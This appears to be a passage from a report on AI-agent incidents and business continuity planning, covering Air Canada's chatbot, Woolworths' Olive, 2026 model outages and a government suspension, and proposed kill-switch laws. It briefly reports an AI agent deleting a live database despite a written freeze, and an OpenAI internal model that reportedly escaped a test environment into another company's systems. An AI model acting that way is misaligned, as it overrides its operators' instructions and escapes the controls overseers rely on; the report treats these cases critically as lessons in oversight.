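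Most of this evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, although Masad confirmed the deletion. The accounts also differ on some details. SaaStr says Lemkin gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, while The Register quotes him on the warnings just after describing a database full of fictional people. The screenshots include the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't a reliable record of the cause, so an investigator should use the logs instead.

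These doubts don't change the main point, which is that the agent could delete live data despite a written instruction to change nothing. The instruction, like a stop command sent to a model, worked only if the agent followed it.

### Air Canada: a wrong answer and who paid for it

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November.

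According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. Three days later an employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

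A customer therefore had to point out the chatbot's mistake to the airline, 86 days after receiving the wrong answer. Other customers may have received the same answer. The airline could have found the mistake earlier by regularly asking the chatbot common questions and comparing its answers with the policy page.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

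News reports often claim more than the decision supports. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* repeats a claim that Air Canada called its chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In the decision, the tribunal used these words to summarize what the airline's argument amounted to. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.

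The tribunal held the company responsible without asking which employee should have found the mistake. Its decision concerns one customer in one province and does not require companies to have model owners or continuous monitoring. Still, a company would be unwise to rely on blaming its software. The damages were small, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. If a hundred customers had the same loss, the company would owe them about C$65,000. Switching off the chatbot would not undo what it had already told them, so the company would also need conversation records to find them.

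### Woolworths: old scripts in a new assistant

In February 2026 customers of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, reported that its AI assistant, Olive, had started talking about its mother. According to The Conversation's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’*, the company's comments to the *Australian Financial Review* suggest that a person had written these lines several years earlier. Olive probably used them when a customer entered something that looked like a date of birth. Woolworths removed the script, saying it did so in response to customer feedback.

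As at Air Canada, customers seem to have noticed the problem before the company acted. The cause resembles Knight's, because an old feature that nobody was thinking about could still run inside a newer system. Testing only the language model would not have revealed the script, which was in the surrounding software. Before launching an agent, a company should list the old scripts, tools and accounts the agent can still use and delete those that nobody needs.

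Further testing of Olive found wrong prices for basic items. These were a more serious problem than the stories about its mother, because customers might rely on the prices when deciding what to buy. A company can often catch such errors automatically by comparing the prices an assistant quotes with those in its database.

### The time between a warning and a stop

In four of the incidents, the published times allow a rough comparison of how long it took to notice the fault and how long to act:

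| Incident | Time to the first warning | From the warning to a response | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 89 minutes before trading began | About 2¼ hours | Staff ignored the emails, then tried to repair a live system |
| Cloudflare, November | 3 minutes | About 3 hours | Staff suspected an attack |
| Cloudflare, December | 3 minutes | 22 minutes | Staff had trouble reaching their tools |
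| Air Canada | 86 days | 3 days, to an admission | The airline did not notice the wrong answer |

Measuring more often would have made little difference to the Cloudflare outages. Even instant detection would have shortened the November outage by only about 2% and the December one by 12%. The retailer's calculation assumes that the loss ends when an alarm goes off, which is reasonable if somebody can block refunds straight away. When the cause is unclear or staff can't reach the switch, responding can take much longer than detecting the fault.

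Air Canada had the opposite problem. The airline did not find the mistake in the 86 days before an employee saw the answer, but that employee accepted within three days that it was misleading. Companies need better monitoring to catch faults that look like normal service. When a fault causes obvious errors, they need people who know what they can switch off and how.

### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

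One well-documented incident can prove that a type of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. At Knight, a rollback spread a fault, and in Cloudflare's December outage, a kill switch caused one. Cloudflare's report, for example, gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the switch's failure but mentions its earlier successful uses in half a sentence.

Companies have little reason to publish a fault that they stopped quickly. Suppose oversight fails to contain a share f of faults, and that the public learns about a share a of these failures and a share b of the faults that oversight contained. The share of published cases in which oversight failed is then:

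f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

If oversight fails for 5% of faults, and half of the failures but only 1% of the successes become public, 72% of published cases will be failures. If oversight fails half the time, the figure will be 98%. A reader who sees mostly failures therefore can't tell whether oversight usually works. Most writers on incidents deliberately collect failures, so their collections can't show how often oversight fails.

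Whether a case becomes public can also depend on how the company treats the customer. If Air Canada had paid Moffatt in February 2023, there would have been no decision. Jalopnik describes a similar dispute at BMW Toronto, where a chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for a car and the dealer then withdrew the offer. The dealer agreed to honour it after the broadcaster CBC got in touch. If the dealer had paid at once, the dispute would probably not have been in the news.

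Reports can also be too confident about what would have prevented an incident. The SEC believes a simple second check of Knight's servers could have averted the loss, and Cloudflare says its new coding rules would have prevented both outages. Both claims are plausible, but it is easier to choose the right check once the cause is known. Neither report includes a count of the harmless changes the same check would delay. Even basic facts can vary. Cloudflare's timeline shows about three hours from the first errors to the main recovery, while its follow-up post puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes.

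A company can get a better estimate from its own records if it logs every alarm and every use of a stop control, including those that go well, but it will still need many cases. If the retailer used its switches 20 times in a year and one use failed, the observed failure rate would be 5%, but the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 25%.

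## Keeping customers served when the agent stops: fallback and continuity plans

When the retailer turns its agent off, customers keep writing at the same rate. If demand is even throughout the day, 1,250 conversations arrive during a three-hour stop. About 13 of the 40 staff are on duty at any time, and together they can handle 250 of those conversations. The other 1,000 customers wait, and each further hour adds about 333. At a busy time, with twice the usual demand and the same staff, 2,250 would be waiting after three hours.

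Stops of this length are not rare. In early September 2026, Anthropic reported that its API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, had been available for 99.5% of the previous 90 days. OpenAI reported 99.94% for its API. That is about 11 hours of downtime in the quarter for Anthropic and a little over one hour for OpenAI. Both figures are averages over many models and customers, so a single business could have had a much better or worse quarter. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collects the figures from the companies' status pages.

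### What goes into the plan

A continuity plan starts with what customers need from the agent and the longest they can wait for each. The retailer might decide that customers can wait 15 minutes to report a stolen account, an hour to change a delivery address and two days for most refunds. Staff can't answer everyone while the agent is stopped, but they can probably answer the few customers with urgent problems.

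For each essential service, employees need written instructions for doing the work without the agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends listing the access employees will need, the people to contact and their deputies, how long each task should take, and the conditions for returning to the agent. It also warns against storing the instructions in a system that depends on the agent. Staff should have offline copies, since a fault could otherwise make both the agent and the instructions unavailable.

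The plan also needs triggers, so that nobody has to debate whether the situation is bad enough. AWS gives two examples: an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, and complete unavailability for five. Neither covers an agent that keeps running but makes more mistakes, which India's draft rules for lenders did cover. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance with contributions from the security vendor Rubrik, calls this the silent-failure problem. The retailer therefore needs at least three triggers:

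| Condition | Example trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | No replies for five minutes | Another model answers questions and staff take urgent cases |
| Degraded | One conversation in five fails or stalls for 15 minutes | New conversations go to the other model |
| Available but wrong | At least 13 errors in the daily sample | Staff check refunds while the agent answers questions |

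The last response needs far fewer people than a full stop. After the update, the agent tries to pay about 1,200 refunds a day, and one person can check 500, so two or three people could check them all.

### Choosing what takes over

The possible fallbacks differ most in how many customers they can serve and in what they share with the agent:

| Fallback | Speed | Capacity | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
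| Staff on duty | Immediate | About 83 conversations an hour | They need the same order system |
| Reserve staff | An hour or more | Depends on numbers and training | They need the same order system |
| Fixed menu | Seconds | Very high, for simple requests only | It may use the same website and order data |
| Another model from the same provider | Seconds or minutes | Close to normal | An outage or legal order may affect both |
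| A second provider's model | Minutes, if engineers have already connected it | Close to normal, if the provider has room | Both providers may use the same data centre |
| Call-back queue | Immediate | Stores requests but resolves none | It needs staff or the agent later |

For a short outage, the retailer could let a second provider's model answer questions but keep refunds switched off. About 125 refunds would wait three hours, which does little harm. If the retailer let the second model issue refunds and it went wrong in 3% of conversations, there would be 25 more wrong refunds than usual, costing $500. Over 19 days, the same model would make 3,800 extra errors, costing $76,000. A roughly tested model may be good enough for an afternoon, but one that might run for weeks needs the same testing and monitoring as the original.

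Leach warns that companies with several suppliers may still depend on one model, one cloud or one piece of connecting software. At the retailer, both models would pay refunds through the same gate, so switching models would not help if the gate failed. Notebookcheck suggests keeping a small model on the company's own hardware. It would be less capable than a large cloud model but would keep working when no outside provider could be reached.

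A fallback can also fail because everyone moves to it at once. In one 40-minute outage, OpenAI accidentally sent far too much web traffic to a small part of its capacity and overloaded it. The retailer should test its second model with a full hour's worth of conversations, about 417, because ten successful test messages wouldn't reveal a limit on its account.

### Working through 1,000 waiting customers

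Suppose the second model isn't available either. The retailer then has staff, a menu and call-backs. In this invented example, the menu resolves 30% of all conversations, mostly questions about opening hours and parcels on their way, and 20 trained employees from other departments join after the first hour:

| Measure | Resolved during the stop | Still waiting after three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Regular staff alone | 250 | 1,000 |
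| Add the menu | 375 more | 625 |
| Add 20 reserve staff | 250 more | 375 |
| Offer call-backs to everyone else | None | 375, each with a promised time |

At $30 an hour each, the reserve staff cost $1,200 for two hours. The table is based on them working as quickly as the regular staff. At half that speed, they would resolve 125 conversations, and 500 customers would still be waiting.

Call-backs let customers get on with their day and make them less likely to write again, but someone still has to answer those customers later. The retailer's regular staff have no time for this even on a normal day, because they are already fully occupied with the 2,000 conversations the agent passes to them.

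Triage, or sorting customers by need, can prevent most of that later work. Of the 1,250 conversations in a three-hour stop, about 250 would need a person even if the agent were working. If staff answered in order of arrival, with no menu or reserves, they would handle 250 conversations, but only about 50 of those would need a person. The other 200 conversations that need a person would still be waiting when the agent came back, and would take 32 hours of overtime. If staff took the difficult cases first, the agent could resolve everything that remained.

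A strict version of this rule would fail a customer with a simple but urgent request, such as correcting the address on a parcel that leaves in an hour. Staff should therefore start with problems that will get worse during the stop, then take the difficult ones. Customers can do much of the sorting by choosing what they need from the menu, although some will pick whichever option sounds most urgent.

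The agent can work through a backlog quickly once it returns, but the gate's limit of 100 refunds an hour will slow it down. In its first hour it would try to pay about 42 new refunds and up to 125 delayed ones. Catching up within the limit would take a little over two hours, which would be better than raising the limit just after a fault.

### Messages and unfinished cases

Duke University's *AI* (2026), a notice to staff and students during an outage on 3 September 2026, is a good example of a clear message. It listed the affected services, said that the problem was not specific to Duke and that there was no estimated repair time, and linked to the help desk. The retailer's customers need to know what they can still do, how to report something urgent and when to expect an answer, but they don't need to know which provider has failed.

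The message should also protect customers from losing out because the agent has stopped. If a customer's returns period ends that afternoon, the retailer can promise to accept the return the next day. It should promise only what it will honour, since the tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

Some customers will be in the middle of a conversation when the agent stops, about 70 of them if conversations last ten minutes on average. Backspace, a telecoms company, asks in an ITWeb article (2026) who owns a customer's unresolved query when an automated channel fails. Unless the plan names someone to take over these queries, the customers may have to start again at the back of the queue.

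Whoever takes over a case needs the order number, the customer's request, and a record of anything the agent has already promised or paid. The retailer should save each message in its own records as it arrives, because the provider's copy may be unavailable during an outage. Before paying a refund, staff should check the gate's log to see whether the agent has already requested it.

### Returning to the agent

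Leach distinguishes restoring a service from restoring trust in it, and argues that a system has not recovered until somebody has validated its behaviour. The amount of checking needed depends on why the agent stopped. After a provider's outage, the model is probably unchanged, so a set of standard questions and a few supervised refunds may be enough. After a run of wrong refunds, the retailer needs the 100-refund test it would use for any restart.

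A service may fail again after it first recovers. On 23 July 2026, a failure during network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers caused errors in ChatGPT and its API. According to OpenAI (2026), services began to recover at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but the supplier's automatic protection against attacks then caused a second disruption. Everything was working again by about 2:26 p.m., nearly seven hours after the first errors. In a separate outage, OpenAI recorded two periods of errors more than an hour and a half apart.

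The retailer should therefore keep its reserve staff on duty after the first sign that the agent is working again. It could send a tenth of conversations to the agent, then half, then all of them, and keep the fallback running for two hours after that. The extra staff time costs some money, but a second failure with nobody on hand would put hundreds more customers in the queue.

### Staff who no longer know the manual process

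The capacity of 250 conversations is realistic only if staff can still do the agent's work. The retailer's team has spent months on difficult cases while the agent handled the ordinary ones. Employees who joined after the launch may never have issued a standard refund by hand. The research on skill loss suggests even experienced staff will have become slower.

If each person could handle four of these conversations an hour instead of the usual six or so, the staff on duty would resolve 160 in three hours, and 1,090 customers would wait. The retailer can find out the real rate only by having staff try it.

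AWS recommends that staff talk through the fallback instructions step by step every quarter, which reveals wrong phone numbers and missing steps, and do the work itself in a test system twice a year. It cites no evidence for these intervals, and a company whose staff or software changes often may need to practise more frequently. AWS also advises training enough people that the plan doesn't depend on one or two.

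A rehearsal in a test system may still be too easy, because nobody is waiting for an answer. A better test is to have staff regularly resolve ordinary conversations without the agent, which also keeps their skills up. If each of the 40 staff did this for an hour a month, it would take five working days and cost $1,200 a month, and it would show how many conversations people can handle.

The software fallback needs a rehearsal as well. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, proposes temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether employees can finish the same task without requesting new access, rewriting prompts or waiting for an engineer. Leach suggests a harder exercise that combines a silent model failure, a problem at a provider and a decision to suspend the agent. This would test whether people can choose between fallbacks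 as well as operate them.

### When several providers fail together: 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all failed within a few hours. Claude's main incident lasted from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC. Grok's began at about the same time and lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes. ChatGPT's problems started at 14:43 UTC. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to be down together.

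Ticong calculates that all three had open incidents for 93 minutes. All three may have been failing at once for less time than that, because OpenAI said it fixed its routing error within about an hour, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

This matters for a plan that relies on two providers. Notebookcheck gives 90-day availability of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's own app. If their failures were independent, both would be down for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or just under three minutes a quarter. That is equivalent to one 93-minute overlap every eight years. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports an earlier joint failure of ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity in June 2024. One joint failure could be bad luck, but two in little more than two years suggest that the failures aren't independent.

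The outages could be linked in at least two ways, one of which is shared equipment. SpaceX blamed Grok's outage on its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies that use its computers. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* points out that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Anthropic said only that infrastructure problems caused its outage, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed. Some reports blamed a Microsoft Azure region instead, but Notebookcheck found no such incident in Azure's official history.

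The other possible link is that customers of a failed service move to another and overload it. Some people suggested this happened to ChatGPT when users of Claude and Grok switched to it. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which doesn't support this, but Perplexity did report a surge in requests during the 2024 outage. A retailer's second provider could be overloaded in the same way if thousands of other businesses had also chosen it as their backup.

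A second provider was probably more useful during the outage than headlines suggested. OpenAI's incident notice covered parts of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, not its API, so an agent that had switched to OpenAI's API might have kept working, though Duke warned its users that other applications built on OpenAI's models could have trouble. A business using Anthropic's Opus 5 might also have kept going by switching to the smaller Sonnet 5, which was not on Anthropic's list of affected models for the long incident. Sonnet 5 had recovered from a separate 19-minute fault half an hour earlier.

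Google's Gemini had no confirmed general outage, but *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) cites outside monitoring that showed a shorter rise in API failures. Google also reported problems with newly created API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. A company that signed up for Gemini that morning as an emergency replacement might therefore have had trouble using it, which is a good reason to set up the account in advance.

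Buying software from a company that uses several models doesn't remove the risk either. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from different providers, had problems that morning, which it blamed on the faults in Claude and Grok. The retailer should ask its suppliers what they would switch to and when they last tried it.

The retailer also shouldn't wait for a provider to announce an outage. OpenAI's status page dated the incident from 14:58, about 15 minutes after the routing error began. With the five-minute trigger, the retailer's own software would have switched about ten minutes earlier.

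### When a model disappears for weeks: June 2026

Some interruptions last far longer than a technical fault. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

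The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for access to be restored separately.

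The retailer could not have covered such a gap with people. Handling the agent's 8,000 conversations a day would have taken 160 extra staff, and a call-back queue would have grown to 152,000 customers. Another model was the only realistic fallback. Anthropic's other models were still available, so in this case a business could have switched to one without changing provider.

Accounts of the effect on businesses differ. NDTV quotes Ashish Tandon, head of the Indian security company Indusface, who called the withdrawal an "operational shock". Forrester's *Total Recall* considers substantial harm unlikely because few companies had built the new models into their products in three days. Forrester's reasoning is more convincing, since none of the executives in NDTV's article names a service that stopped. But Forrester drew its conclusion from the dates rather than from a survey of customers, and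 withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would have disrupted them much more.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* told companies to find every piece of software that called the two models, including internal tools, sales systems and customer workflows, then disable or redirect the affected connections. That is slow work on a Friday evening if a company has no existing list. Forrester recommends an inventory of every workflow that depends on a single model, which a company can prepare beforehand.

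LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests to models from many providers, suspended Claude Fable 5 over what it called a usage-policy matter. According to its notice, *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, software that requested Fable 5 by name received an error, while software that let the service choose a model got a different one. Automatic switching keeps an agent running, but the new model may handle refunds differently. The retailer should have the gate block refunds after any unplanned switch until staff have checked a sample.

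Forrester also warns against simply replacing an American provider with a European or Chinese one, because a foreign government could interfere too. It still suggests considering foreign providers as a back-up, along with models that a company runs itself. Using providers from two countries makes it less likely that one government order will cut off both models, but the company then has to check two sets of legal and privacy rules.

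### When the agent needs help all at once

An agent can overwhelm a company's staff even while it is still running. On 20 December 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark across a large part of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo, its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that answers came late. Some cars stood still and added to the traffic jams.

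Waymo's remote staff were part of its normal service and also its fallback for unusual situations. That works when unusual situations arrive one at a time, but a power cut gave much of the fleet the same problem at once. The retailer has a similar weakness. If a postal strike left its agent too uncertain to resolve a tenth of the conversations it normally does, staff would receive 800 more a day, 40% above their capacity.

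A plan that starts only when the agent is unavailable would not take effect in either case. The retailer therefore also needs a trigger based on the length of the queue for staff, and a simple answer the agent can give when many customers have the same question. During a postal strike, the agent could give everyone the same approved statement about late parcels and pass customers to staff only if they report a different problem.

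Waymo's response to a different problem in November 2026 was more limited. California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were still running on city streets a week later. Passengers presumably had slower journeys, but most of the service continued. Stopping only the affected part of a service leaves a company with less to replace.

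### The proposed kill switch laws

The June order used export controls, which the government had not previously applied to access to AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access. Members of Congress have since proposed a more direct power in the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. IT Brew reports that they introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems.

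According to Gartner's *First Take* (2026), the bill would require major developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the federal government order a shutdown or slowdown in an emergency. Gartner warns business customers that a provider might also remove a tool or limit requests to avoid penalties. A continuity plan therefore has to cover a model that slows down or loses an ability, as well as one that disappears.

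Two related proposals followed in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents, though the standards would not themselves shut any agent down. The AI Emergency Button Act concerns the ability to shut down AI systems. ITPro reports that an attempt to fast-track the Senate version failed on 16 September and that a House version followed on 24 September. At the end of September, none of these bills had become law.

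Supporters argue that an emergency power is useful even if nobody expects to need it often. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a mandatory kill switch would set a minimum standard for developers and let customers rely on controls they could verify rather than on a vendor's assurances. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio expects clear rules to make businesses more willing to invest in AI.

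Barlet also warns that if the government used the switch too readily, or without clear standards, it could disrupt many businesses overnight. This is the main argument against the idea from a customer's point of view. Guccione thinks smaller companies would suffer most because more of them depend on the same few models. A shop with one AI agent and two employees can't easily pay for a second provider or keep 20 people in reserve.

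Others doubt that a general switch could work at all. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes that AI also runs on phones, laptops and private networks, so officials would have to find every copy before they could stop it. This is a strong objection to any promise that a government could turn off all AI. It is much weaker for models that people use only through a provider, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two of them within hours.

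The June order showed businesses that the government can already stop a model. Anthropic objected to that order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. A good law could make interruptions easier to plan for by limiting who can order one, which customers it affects and how long it can last before a review. It could not guarantee much notice, since an emergency power that took a week to use would be of little value, so the retailer would still need a second model it could switch to the same evening.
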